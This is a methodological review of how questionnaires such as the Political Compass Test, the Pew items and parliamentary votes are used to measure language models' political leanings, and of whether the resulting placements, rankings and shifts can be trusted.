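# What value questionnaires can show about language models: placements, rankings and shifts

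## What is being claimed about a model's values, and what a questionnaire score contains

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask such models political and moral questions, and researchers have tried to identify the positions and values expressed in the replies. They have mostly used survey methods, giving the model a multiple-choice questionnaire written for people and scoring its answers as they would a person's. From the scores they conclude that a model leans left, that it is to the left of a competitor's model, or that a round of training moved it left. These conclusions depend on different assumptions, so showing that the scores are unstable does not by itself show which conclusion is undermined.

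Developers train a model in two phases. During pre-training it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of books, articles and websites. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call the result a base model in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research that applies psychological tests to models. Post-training is everything that follows, chiefly fine-tuning on example answers and then preference optimisation, which shifts the model towards replies that human judges prefer. The assistants that the public uses have gone through both phases. A base model only continues a text, so it may follow a questionnaire item with an answer or with more items. A post-trained model usually follows the instruction to answer, or declines. Researchers use questionnaires to test whether post-training moves a model's politics, but this is difficult because post-training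 also changes how a model handles a questionnaire.

### From statement to score

For one popular questionnaire, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) uses prompt templates with up to four parts: a question asking for the model's opinion, the statement itself, the answer options, and an instruction to pick one of them. Researchers add the instruction because many models otherwise discuss the statement without choosing.

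Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe their procedure closely enough to follow an answer all the way to the score. They send each of 62 statements in a separate call, with no record of the earlier ones, so that one answer cannot influence the next. The model returns a single digit, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree". A table of weights, which they took from an earlier study of ChatGPT by Motoki and colleagues, turns that digit into points on an economic or a social axis. They average the points for each statement over four runs, add them up within each axis, and convert the sums into coordinates:

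$$\text{economic} = \frac{\text{sum}}{8} + 0.38, \qquad \text{social} = \frac{\text{sum}}{19.5} + 2.41$$

An economic sum of −48.5, for instance, becomes −5.68, which is the score they report for OpenAI's GPT-4o in English.

Repeated runs are informative only if the model's answers can vary. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so a second run gives essentially the same answers as the first. Levy Yeyati and colleagues set it to 0.5 so that each run sampled new answers. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, don't sample answers but compute the expected score directly from the probability that a model assigns to each of the four options.

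Either way, the researcher has to make many choices that the questionnaire leaves open. Debevc and colleagues varied eight of them, including the language, the framing text, the wording of the instruction, the letters or digits that label the options, and the order of the options. A *condition* is one complete set of these choices, including anything the prompt reveals about who is asking. A model can answer the same statement differently in different conditions, even when the only difference is whether the prompt asks for its "thoughts" or its "view".

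### Three instruments

The Political Compass Test has been online since 2001. According to its host website, The Political Compass, a single left–right line works for economics but misdescribes social attitudes, so the test adds a social scale. The test has 62 single-sentence statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four answer options and no neutral one. The economic axis runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the social axis from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). The site does not publish its scoring rule, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random answer sheets and inferred the weights from the resulting coordinates. In their reconstruction, 18 statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis, and one towards neither. Going from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement moves the economic coordinate by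 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points on the social axis for a social statement.

The Pew opinion items come from the American Trends Panel, a series of polls by the Pew Research Center in the United States. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled 1,498 questions from 15 of these polls. They compared the model's probabilities for the answer options with the distribution of human answers, either for all respondents or for one of 60 demographic groups. Their measure is based on how far probability would have to move along the ordered options to turn one distribution into the other, rescaled so that 1 means identical and 0 means as far apart as possible. If every human picks the first of four options, a model that puts all its probability on the second option scores two thirds on that question, and a model that puts it all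 on the fourth scores zero. The score measures how similar the model's answers are to those of a group of people and does not give the model a coordinate.

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes fictional people and asks how much each one resembles the respondent, on a six-point scale. The original 40-item version covers ten basic values. One of its portraits, quoted in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025), reads "It is important to her to be rich." A revised version has 57 items for 19 values, and *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) gave it to six models, 300 times each. The revised version is usually scored by averaging the three items for each value and then subtracting the respondent's mean over all 57, as *AI and My Values* (2026) describes for human participants. The subtraction corrects for a respondent who rates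 everything highly. A score of zero means that the value matters to the respondent about as much as their average value does. The zero point therefore depends on the respondent's own answers, whereas the Political Compass uses one fixed by the test's makers.

### Four claims

The English results of Levy Yeyati and colleagues can illustrate the four kinds of statement that researchers make from such scores.

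- *Placement*: GPT-4o stands at −5.7 on the economic axis.
- *Region claim*: GPT-4o is left of centre on the economic axis.
- *Ranking*: GPT-4o is economically to the left of Mistral Large, which scores −4.9.
- *Directional shift*: between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models moved in the libertarian direction, from −3.9 to −6.1 on the social axis.

A placement requires more of the questionnaire than a ranking or a shift does. For −5.7 to describe GPT-4o, the numbers on the scale must have a fixed meaning that is the same for models and people. The effects of language, wording and format on the score must also be small or have averaged out. The Political Compass makes a large claim of this kind when it presents its test as profiling political personalities "applicable to all democracies". Its coordinates also depend on constants that the conversion formulas add by convention. A model whose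 weighted answers summed to zero on both axes would be placed at 0.38 and 2.41. Different constants would move every placement but leave the differences between models unchanged, because the constants cancel when one score is subtracted from another.

A region claim can be true even if the score has a large error. GPT-4o's score could be five points too low and the model would still be left of zero. But the claim needs a meaningful reference point, which on the Political Compass is the origin. With the Pew items, a researcher can use a human group instead and claim, for example, that a model's answers resemble those of liberals more than those of conservatives. The model's distance from the reference point must then be larger than the possible error in that direction.

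Ranking two models doesn't require a centre, but it does require *measurement invariance*, which means that items relate to the measured trait in the same way in every group compared. If one model's answer to "all authority should be questioned" depends on how it treats questions of state power, and another's depends on a trained habit of recommending critical thinking, then their social scores measure different things and their order has no clear meaning. The gap between the models must also be larger than the error in it, and gaps can be tiny. In English, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 differ by 0.03 points on the economic axis, while both lie more than 5.5 points from zero.

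To claim that training moved a model's values in a particular direction, invariance has to hold across training. If post-training only makes a model avoid the two "strongly" options, it will still agree and disagree with the same statements as before, but its coordinates will usually drift towards the middle, so it will appear more moderate. Whether that counts as a change in its politics depends on the definition, but it is hardly what people mean by a move to the right.

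### What a score contains

All four claims draw on the same number, and it helps to write that number as a sum. For model $m$ in condition $c$, on one axis,

$$S_{mc} = A_m + B_c + G_{mc} + e$$

$A_m$ is the model's average over the conditions under study. $B_c$ is the *shared error*, the amount that condition $c$ adds to every model's score. $G_{mc}$ is the *model-specific error*, the further amount that condition $c$ adds to model $m$'s score. The last term, $e$, is random noise that differs from run to run. By convention, $B$ averages to zero over the conditions, and $G$ averages to zero over the conditions for each model and over the models in each condition. Without this convention, one could divide the same scores among the terms in many different ways.

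$A_m$ is an average over the conditions the researcher included, so it should not be treated as the model's true position. A researcher who uses only English prompts, for example, gets an average over English prompts. $A_m$ also contains whatever the instrument adds to the score in every condition.

Averaging more runs reduces the noise. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model answering at random would have a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, or standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. Averaging four runs halves these standard deviations. But repeating the same prompt doesn't reduce $B$ or $G$, no matter how many runs are averaged. Those terms shrink only when the researcher varies the condition and averages over the variations.

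Model-specific error can have a simple cause, such as a habit of always picking the first option. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model with this habit scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis when the first option is "strongly disagree". If one model has the habit and another doesn't, the order of the options gives the first an authoritarian score unrelated to the statements but doesn't affect the second model's score.

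Now compare two models in the same condition by subtracting one score from the other:

$$S_{1c} - S_{2c} = (A_1 - A_2) + (G_{1c} - G_{2c}) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

The shared error $B_c$ has gone. The model-specific errors remain, and so does the noise, which now comes from two sources.

Comparing two versions of one model gives the same formula, with "after" and "before" in place of 1 and 2. The hope is that relatives react to a prompt in similar ways. To see what that buys, split the model-specific error into a part $K_c$ that training leaves alone and a part $H_c$ that training alters. Then

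$$S_{\text{after},c} - S_{\text{before},c} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) + (H_{\text{after},c} - H_{\text{before},c}) + (e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}})$$

$K_c$ and $B_c$ cancel, but $H_c$ stays. So the comparison removes only what did not change in training, and we can't tell from the formula how much that is. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) uses Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which share their base weights and differ only in post-training. Any systematic difference between their scores therefore comes from post-training, but it may lie in their averages or in how each model reacts to a particular prompt.

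### Two models in three conditions

This example uses two invented models, P and Q, and three conditions, such as three wordings of the same instruction. The scores have no noise and are on an economic axis where zero is the centre and negative numbers are left-wing.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, model P | −5 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| First version, model Q | −4 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
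| Second version, model P | −8 | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Second version, model Q | −5 | −4 | −3 | −4 |

In the first version, all the error is shared. Condition 1 moves both models three points to the left, condition 2 moves neither, and condition 3 moves both three points to the right. No coordinate can be trusted, since P is at −5 or +1 depending on the wording, and even the claim that P is left of centre is false in condition 3. The ranking holds in all three conditions because Q is always exactly one point to the right of P.

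The second version keeps the one-point gap between the averages, but the conditions move P by three points and Q by one. In condition 1, the shared error is −2, and the model-specific errors are −1 for P and +1 for Q. In condition 3, all these signs are reversed. P is therefore three points to the left of Q in condition 1 and one point to its right in condition 3. A researcher who used only condition 3 would publish the wrong order. Both models are left of centre in every condition.

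The same figures can describe a directional shift if P is a model before some round of training and Q is the same model afterwards. In the first version, training moves the score one point to the right whatever the wording. In the second, it moves the score three points right, one point right, or one point left, depending on the wording.

So neither kind of claim is safer by logic alone, and the sizes of the errors and gaps have to be measured. A region claim holds in a given condition as long as $B_c + G_{mc} + e$ does not move the model across the reference point. A ranking holds as long as the difference in model-specific error, plus noise, does not reverse the gap between the two models' averages. The region claim is exposed to one more source of error, but the models may be much farther from the reference point than from each other, as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are in the English results.

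To measure $B_c$ and $G_{mc}$ separately, researchers have to put several models through the same set of conditions. If a wording moves one model three points to the left, that model's scores can't show whether the wording would move every model three points or only this one. Generalisability theory, the branch of psychometrics that Hung applied to models, divides up the variance in data of this shape. It distinguishes relative error from absolute error, as *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) does in a clinical setting. Relative error, which affects rankings, contains only the interactions with the thing measured. Absolute error, which affects placements and region claims, also contains the effects common to everything measured.

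## The case for stating which side a model is on

Careful defenders of absolute claims defend a claim about which side a model is on, not its exact position. They can accept that different wording would have produced a different number, but they maintain that reasonable changes to the questions rarely move a popular chatbot to the other side. Their evidence is mostly that researchers have given different questionnaires to different models and have kept finding the models on the left.

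### The early tests

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, gave ChatGPT three questionnaires within weeks of its release in November 2022. The German Wahl-O-Mat, with 38 statements, and the Dutch StemWijzer, with 30, are voting advice applications, online tools that compare a voter's answers with the positions of political parties. The third questionnaire was the Political Compass Test. They then ran the German and Political Compass statements five more times: unchanged, in reverse order, with polite phrases added, with each statement negated, and in Spanish.

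On the German statements, ChatGPT agreed most with the Greens (72.4%), then the Socialists (67.1%) and the Social Democrats (64.5%). The Liberals and the Conservatives both scored 55.3%, and the Nationalists 38.2%. These scores varied a good deal in the extra runs. The Greens' score ranged from 65.8% to 78.9%, and repeating the same prompts lowered it by 6.6 points. But in all six runs the three left-wing parties all scored higher than the other three, though once by only 1.3 points. The order of the Liberals and the Conservatives changed from run to run. In the Dutch test the Greens again came first, and on the Political Compass ChatGPT landed in the left-libertarian quadrant all six times.

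In their list of early results, Röttger and colleagues give this Political Compass result as about −7 on the economic axis and −5 on the social axis. A month later, David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic published a separate test of ChatGPT, with scores of about −5 on both axes. The two results fall in the same quadrant, but their economic scores differ by about two points, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large in the English results of Levy Yeyati and colleagues.

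Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, then extended the exercise to 24 conversational models and 11 questionnaires. Each model took each questionnaire ten times, which makes 2,640 sittings. He wrapped every statement in a randomly chosen pair of neutral opening and closing phrases, and had GPT-3.5 match each reply to one of the allowed answers. On a sample of replies, its matches agreed with his own 93% of the time. Six of the questionnaires have an economic or left–right scale with a neutral score:

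| Test | Neutral score | Mean of 24 models | Standard deviation | Distance left of neutral, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test | 0 | −3.69 | 1.74 | 2.1 |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | 0 | −3.19 | 1.57 | 2.0 |
| Eysenck Political Test | 0 | −11.68 | 7.24 | 1.6 |
| Political Coordinates Test | 0 | −11.43 | 10.68 | 1.1 |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | 50 | 33.25 | 15.91 | 1.1 |
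| Nolan Test | 50 | not significantly different from neutral | | |

The Nolan Test is the exception, and Rozado had no explanation for it. Results on the social axes were also less uniform. The models averaged −4.19 on the Political Compass's social axis, well on the libertarian side, but showed no significant lean on the corresponding axis of the Political Spectrum Quiz.

The standard deviations in the table measure how much the 24 models differ from one another. They don't include any error that a questionnaire adds to every model alike, so we can't use a distance of two standard deviations to judge how likely the whole group is to be left of a meaningful centre.

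Rozado also responded to Röttger and colleagues, whose title uses a "spinning arrow" as an image for scores that change with the prompt. He replied that his results leaned the same way across retakes, models and tests. The median spread over ten retakes was 8% of the score. Random answers gave results near the centre, so noise alone would not produce a left lean. However, fixed habits, such as always choosing the same option, can also produce a lean, and this argument does not rule them out.

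### Parties as reference points

Hartmann and colleagues' German test compares the model with parties whose positions are public. A claim about which side the model is on then becomes "closer to the Greens than to the Conservatives", which anyone can check against the parties' answers. This comparison doesn't depend on where the centre of a scale lies, which the makers of an online quiz have to decide. But it still relies on the few dozen statements that the makers of a voting advice application chose.

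Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, replaced the chosen statements with parliamentary motions. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch lower house (2022–2024), 10,584 from the Norwegian Storting (2018–2024) and 2,480 from the Spanish Congress of Deputies (2016–2025), along with the votes of 15 Dutch, 9 Norwegian and 10 Spanish parties. They aimed to include every motion put to a vote in each period, to avoid selecting motions themselves. They kept only the clauses that propose an action, because the preambles often argue for it.

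Chen and colleagues gave each model one motion at a time and told it to reply only with a vote for or against. On Spanish motions, it could also abstain, as deputies can. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a Norwegian and a Spanish model, each on its own country's motions. All are small or old by 2026 standards. The researchers coded the votes of both models and parties as 1 for a motion, −1 against it and 0 for a Spanish abstention, then compared the models with the parties in two ways.

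The simpler comparison measures how often a model and a party vote the same way. In the Netherlands, the models agreed most with left-wing parties such as the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals and GroenLinks-PvdA, and least with the far-right PVV and FvD. In Norway, they agreed most with the Red Party, the Socialist Left and the Greens, moderately with Labour, and least with the Conservatives and the right-populist Progress Party. In Spain, they agreed most with the left-wing parties and very little with the conservative PP or the far-right Vox.

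On this measure, a model that votes for nearly everything will agree most with whichever parties vote for the most motions, whatever their politics.

The second comparison puts models and parties on one map. Its axes come from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10. One scale is economic left–right. The other, called GAL–TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Nobody has rated the models, so Chen and colleagues had to infer their positions from their votes:

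1. They took the parties' votes and expert ratings, and used partial least squares regression to find the weighted sums of votes that vary most closely with the ratings.
2. They tested the result by leaving out one party at a time and predicting its ratings from its votes. The votes recovered between 81% and 97% of the variance in the ratings.
3. They applied the same weights, unchanged, to each model's votes, which gave the model a coordinate on both scales.

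The Norwegian map fits the region claim best, with the models close to Labour, the Socialist Left, the Red Party and the Greens. In Spain the models form a diagonal line between the moderate left and the centre, nearest to the centre-left PSOE and two Catalan parties, the left-wing ERC and the centrist Junts. The Dutch map fits less well. The models score about 4 to 6 on the economic scale, which Chen and colleagues call centre-left, although that range straddles the midpoint. On GAL–TAN they score about 5 to 6, near the Christian democrats of the CDA and the ChristenUnie, while the progressive parties are at 1 to 2.

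The same Dutch votes place the models closest to the left when measured by agreement, but near the middle when projected onto the map. This may be because a model votes less consistently than a disciplined party, which could move it towards the middle of the map even if it sides with the left more often than with the right. The regression would give coordinates even to random votes, so it would help to see where it places them.

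The results held up when Chen and colleagues reworded the prompts. They added detail to the Dutch and Norwegian prompts, replaced "for" and "against" with other pairs of labels, and reversed the order of the labels. The smaller open models changed a noticeable share of their votes and the two GPT models changed few, but the maps and patterns of agreement stayed nearly the same.

They also ran a test that doesn't depend on which motions parliament debated. They attributed the same motion to each party in turn and measured how the model's support changed from the version with no party named. Naming a right-wing party lowered support in most models, with a strong effect in GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Exceptions included Mistral-7B, whose support fell when a motion was attributed to nearly any Norwegian party, and Llama 2, whose support tended to rise whichever party the prompt named.

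Comparing a model with real parties addresses the complaints that online quizzes have unknown makers, unpublished weights and hand-picked statements. It doesn't provide a universal centre, however. Hartmann and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT looked less liberal among the Dutch parties than among the German ones, and attributed this to the greater strength of liberalism in Dutch politics. The comparison also doesn't remove the forced choice, since a model that must reply "for" or "against" is as constrained as one that must tick a box.

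### A better questionnaire and a smaller lean

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) kept the questionnaire format but tried to improve the questions. They object that the makers of the Political Compass Test say little about how they developed or pretested its statements, and that some statements are loaded and others irrelevant, such as the one on whether astrology explains things accurately. They instead used the political items from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They ran both instruments, with a total of 89 statements, on the same 11 models.

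Two of the researchers labelled each statement as left or right, and as economic or cultural. GPT-4 then wrote a paraphrase of each statement and a version expressing the opposite political view. The researchers combined these three versions with ten introductions and gave each model all 30 forms of every statement three times, collecting 88,110 responses in total. Nine of the ten introductions let the model answer freely, and the researchers trained a classifier to sort the replies into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. They discarded the third of the data for which the classifier's confidence was lowest.

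Their score compares how a model treats the two kinds of statement:

$$\text{lean} = \frac{(\text{agree}_R - \text{disagree}_R) - (\text{agree}_L - \text{disagree}_L)}{2}$$

Here $\text{agree}_R$ is the share of answers that agree with right-wing statements, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agreed with everything, both brackets would equal 1 and its score would be zero, so a tendency to agree doesn't count as a political position.

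No model came out clearly on the right. Models trained to follow instructions were mostly on the left, but even the furthest was only about halfway to the corner of the chart, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. The Political Compass Test placed GPT-3.5 further left overall than the survey items did, and both versions of Mistral further left on cultural questions. The survey items have the better pedigree, but it is unclear whether the test exaggerated these models' lean, because there is no outside measurement of a model's politics to check either instrument against.

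The two instruments also ranked the models differently. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order, was 0.71 on the economic dimension and 0.6 on the cultural one. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so if there were no ties, about 8 pairs changed order on the economic dimension and 11 on the cultural one.

### The sign of a lean and its size

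These results support a distinction between the sign of a lean, meaning which side of the reference point a model is on, and its size, meaning how far away it is. Suppose that a model's real distance from the reference point is $\theta$, negative for left, and that instrument $j$ reports

$$\text{score}_j = a_j + k_j\theta$$

with $k_j$ greater than zero. The factor $k_j$ stretches or shrinks the scale. An instrument with twice the $k$ of another makes every model look twice as far out, but no model changes sides. The offset $a_j$ is more dangerous because it moves the zero. If $\theta$ is −2 and $k_j$ is 1, an offset of +3 puts a left-leaning model at +1.

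An instrument can therefore be useless for the size of a lean and still get its sign right, provided that its offset is small next to the lean. GPT-3.5 is left of centre on both of Faulborn and colleagues' instruments, which disagree about how far. GPT-4 is so near zero that a modest offset could put it on either side, and the same evidence leaves its sign in doubt. (The real differences between the two instruments must be messier than one stretch and one offset, since neither could have changed the order of any pair of models.)

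A small average lean also doesn't mean that a model's views are moderate. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models whose strong positions cancel out in the average. In political conversations, xAI's Grok took conservative positions on security and liberal ones on social justice. The side a model leans toward on average may therefore not be the side it takes on a given issue.

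### Could all the instruments share a bias?

The main objection to arguing from replication is that the instruments could all be offset in the same direction, in which case they would agree and still be wrong. Rozado's eleven questionnaires are not independent of one another, because they all consist of short, abstract statements written for human test-takers and all make the respondent choose an answer. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) calls the reliance on such instruments a persistent limitation of research on political bias.

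Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, concedes that any single method may have a "calibration bias", so he uses four. He asked 20 conversational models for thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He counted how often they used two-word phrases typical of Democrats in the US Congress, such as "gun violence", or of Republicans, such as "balanced budget". He had GPT-4o mini label the recommendations as left, centrist or right, and rate the sentiment of the comments towards 290 politicians, judges and journalists. Fourth, he gave the models three ordinary political tests. All four methods placed the conversational models on the left on average, and on the phrase count every model was closer to the Democrats.

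Each method may have its own offset. Rozado points out that Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday English, and consistent with this, a model he had trained on right-wing writing scored only slightly Republican. GPT-4o mini may have its own idea of what counts as centrist. A fair writer might be warmer about some of the 290 people than others for reasons other than party. But these possible faults have little to do with one another or with the wording of an online quiz, and the left lean would be an illusion only if they all shifted the results to the left. This argument is good, but it is weaker than the use of four methods suggests, because the first three analyse texts from the same two batches.

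Studies with human reference points add to the case. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) asked ChatGPT 16 questions on political economy, compared its answers with those of respondents to the European Social Survey, and found that it was further left than it had placed itself. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises a study in which people rated models' answers directly and perceived a leftward slant in the US context. Together with the parliamentary votes and the World Values Survey items, these studies provide evidence from several formats and sources. They can't rule out a habit that shows up in all of them, such as approving of any proposal that sounds protective. But if such a habit decides how a model votes on thousands of motions, it is arguably part of what people mean by a political lean.

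### How far the agreement reaches

The agreement covers conversational models but not base models. In Rozado's 2024 tests, base models' scores were hard to tell from random answers, and his own reading of their replies matched the automatic reading only 56% of the time. In his 2025 study, the political tests put base models near the centre, while the other three methods found a mild left lean. Faulborn and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when told "Please respond to the provided statement."

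The evidence for which side a model is on is also stronger on the left–right axis than on the social one, as the Dutch map and the Political Spectrum Quiz both show. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, but some covers later ones. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* cites a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 political statements by the software company Promptfoo, on which the leading models of the time all scored left of centre and Claude Opus 4 was the closest to neutral.

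The formats that give matching results mostly ask models for opinions, advice or commentary; the main exception is the parliamentary votes. Results may differ when models make concrete decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found nine models closest to the centre parties on 48 Swiss referenda.

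## The case for trusting only rankings between models

On one view, a questionnaire can rank language models correctly even when every score is wrong, just as a kitchen scale that reads 300 grams when empty still shows which of two parcels is heavier. People who hold this view doubt that a score of zero means political neutrality, and they accept that a questionnaire's format may push scores to one side. But if the format pushes every model's score by the same amount, the order of the models doesn't change.

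The argument depends on the models sharing the same error. A magnet under a scale's pan would raise the reading for an iron parcel but not for a wooden one, and could make the lighter parcel appear heavier. So anyone who trusts rankings has to show that the gaps between models are large compared with the model-specific error, $G_{mc}$.

### Many models, three questionnaires

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed data on this in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. They used the Political Compass Test and two other online questionnaires. SapplyValues has 46 statements and separate axes for economics, authority and cultural progressivism. 8Values has 70 statements and four axes. The models had to reply with only a code for one of the permitted answers, and the researchers submitted the answers to each questionnaire's own scoring page.

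In the first part of the study, 26 models took each questionnaire ten times with an identical prompt. In the second part, seven models took each questionnaire once with each of ten lead-in phrases, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition". The researchers adapted these phrases from Röttger and colleagues. They kept the wording of the statements the same because they thought a reworded questionnaire would need new evidence that it still measured the same thing.

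The paper is inconsistent about its models. The abstract gives the number as 26, but the main chart shows 33, which combines 26 from the first part with seven from the second. Sakhawat and colleagues call the seven a subset of the 26, but most are different models or versions. They also list Mistral Large and Qwen 3.5 Flash among the seven, but report results for Mistral Medium and Qwen3 235B. Their headline figure, that 96.3% of models fall in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass, refers to the first part, where 25 of 26 did (96.2%). The exception was Cohere's Command R, which scored slightly on the authoritarian side. In the second part, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on the economic axis, while the other six scored between −2.5 and −6.3.

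The second part produces 70 scores on each axis, one for every pairing of a model with a phrase. A two-way analysis of variance divides the variation in these scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the phrase, and a remainder. Let $\bar S$ be the mean of all 70 scores, $\bar S_m$ the mean for model $m$ over the ten phrases, and $\bar S_c$ the mean for phrase $c$ over the seven models. Then

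$$SS_{\text{total}} = \sum_{m,c}(S_{mc}-\bar S)^2, \qquad SS_{\text{model}} = 10\sum_m(\bar S_m-\bar S)^2, \qquad SS_{\text{wording}} = 7\sum_c(\bar S_c-\bar S)^2$$

Eta-squared, written $\eta^2$, is the share of the total that comes from one source:

$$\eta^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{SS_{\text{model}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}, \qquad \eta^2_{\text{wording}} = \frac{SS_{\text{wording}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

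The model's share reflects differences in $A_m$, and the wording's share reflects the shared error $B_c$. The remainder combines the model-specific error $G_{mc}$ with random noise. The researchers would have had to run each model several times with each phrase to separate the two.

| Axis | $\eta^2$ for model | $\eta^2$ for wording | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8Values, economic | 0.981 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
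| Political Compass, economic | 0.969 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Political Compass, social | 0.948 | 0.006 | 0.046 |
| SapplyValues, economic | 0.945 | 0.009 | 0.046 |
| SapplyValues, progressive | 0.901 | 0.017 | 0.082 |

Sakhawat and colleagues chose these five axes for their main results. Their appendix covers all nine, with slightly different figures. The model accounts for at least 96% of the variance on eight axes and 73% on the ninth, the SapplyValues authority axis.

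### Does a small wording effect favour rankings?

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that scores are largely stable when the wording changes, which is a fair reading of their table. Across the ten phrases, a model's economic score on the Political Compass had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points on a 20-point scale. But this result supports placements as much as rankings, because if changing the phrase barely affects any model's score, both the models' coordinates and their order are stable.

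Rankings would have the advantage if the wording had a large effect on all models and the remainder was small. In the table, the remainder is several times larger than the wording's share of the variance on every axis. Noise alone would make the wording's share about one sixth of the remainder in a table of this size, and the actual ratios are close to that. None of the wording effects was statistically significant, so there was hardly any shared error for a comparison to remove. A difference between two models also contains the errors of both, which makes it less precise than a single coordinate in this experiment.

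The experiment used the same language, forced choice, answer codes and option order in all ten conditions, so it could not detect any bias they caused. Someone who trusts only rankings can reply that these are the most worrying sources of error, but the experiment also can't show whether such a bias affects all models equally. Other researchers have found pairs of models whose order changes with the language of the prompt.

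Even adding a lead-in phrase may change scores, and by more for some models than for others. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both halves of the study, and its average economic score was −5.3 without a phrase and −6.3 with one. Llama 4 Maverick, which also seems to have been tested in both, moved only from −4.2 to −4.0. Something else may have changed between the two halves, so the phrase isn't necessarily the cause.

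$\eta^2$ is also a flawed measure of reliability because it depends on how different the chosen models are. On the Political Compass economic axis, the model accounts for 90% of the variance when the 26 models in the first part answer an identical prompt, and for 97% when seven models answer ten different prompts. Varying the prompt adds a source of error, which should lower the figure, but the wider spread of the seven models raised it. Their average economic scores have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, mostly because of Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with 1.4 points for the 26 models.

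Using the means and standard deviations in the appendix, we can repeat the calculation for smaller groups. Model identity accounts for 99% of the variance in economic scores across all seven models, 97% without Grok 4.1 Fast, and about 16% for Llama 4 Maverick and the Qwen model alone, whose averages are −4.0 and −4.1. These two models are so close that a different phrase could easily reverse their order, even though the questionnaire is no less precise for them. We therefore can't infer from a high $\eta^2$ for a whole group that the order of two neighbouring models is reliable.

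### Do other questionnaires give the same order?

If a questionnaire adds its own error to the scores, using a second questionnaire tests a ranking better than rewording the first does. The correlations Sakhawat and colleagues report for economics look very encouraging. The economic axis of the Political Compass correlates at 0.92 with that of 8Values and at 0.91 with that of SapplyValues.

However, the p-values the researchers report fit 70 observations, which suggests that these correlations come from the seven models and ten phrases rather than the 26 models. Ten scores from the same model are not independent, and one outlying model can raise a correlation a lot. The researchers' averages for the 26 models give a correlation of about 0.71 with 8Values and 0.53 with SapplyValues. Without Grok 4, the only one of the 26 to score on the economic right of SapplyValues, the second figure falls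 to about 0.37.

The economic axes of the Political Compass and SapplyValues have a correlation of 0.53, and they put many pairs of models in opposite orders. Of the 325 possible pairs among the 26 models, about 120 are reversed. Many of these pairs have similar scores, but some do not. GPT-5 is 2.1 points to the left of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the Political Compass and 2.4 points to its right on SapplyValues, and both gaps are much larger than the variation between runs.

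The same averages are much more consistent about which side the models are on. Twenty-five of the 26 models are on the economic left on all three questionnaires, and only Grok 4 changes sides. A bias shared by all three questionnaires could explain that consistency, so it doesn't prove that the models are left-wing. Still, these data make it hard to argue for trusting only rankings.

The social axis of the Political Compass, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, barely correlates with the SapplyValues authority axis (0.03 in the smaller dataset and 0.05 across the 26 models), although we would expect the two to order models similarly. Noise can't explain this, because the authority scores, though less stable than the others, still differ reliably between models. The social axis correlates much more strongly with SapplyValues' measure of cultural progressivism (0.72 in the smaller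 dataset and 0.64 across the 26 models, once both axes point the same way). Sakhawat and colleagues infer that the social axis mainly reflects cultural values when models take the test. A researcher could therefore rank models on it quite reliably and still be wrong to call one more authoritarian than another.

### Two attempts to rank models without a centre

Rozado also combined the results of the four methods he used in 2025 into one ranking of 20 conversational models. He converted each method's results into z-scores. A model's z-score is its distance from the group's average in standard deviations, so it doesn't depend on where a method puts its zero or what units it uses. He averaged each model's four z-scores and ordered the models from least to most politically biased. Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, ranked as the least biased, followed by xAI's Grok Beta. GPT-4o was 17th, and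 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash were last.

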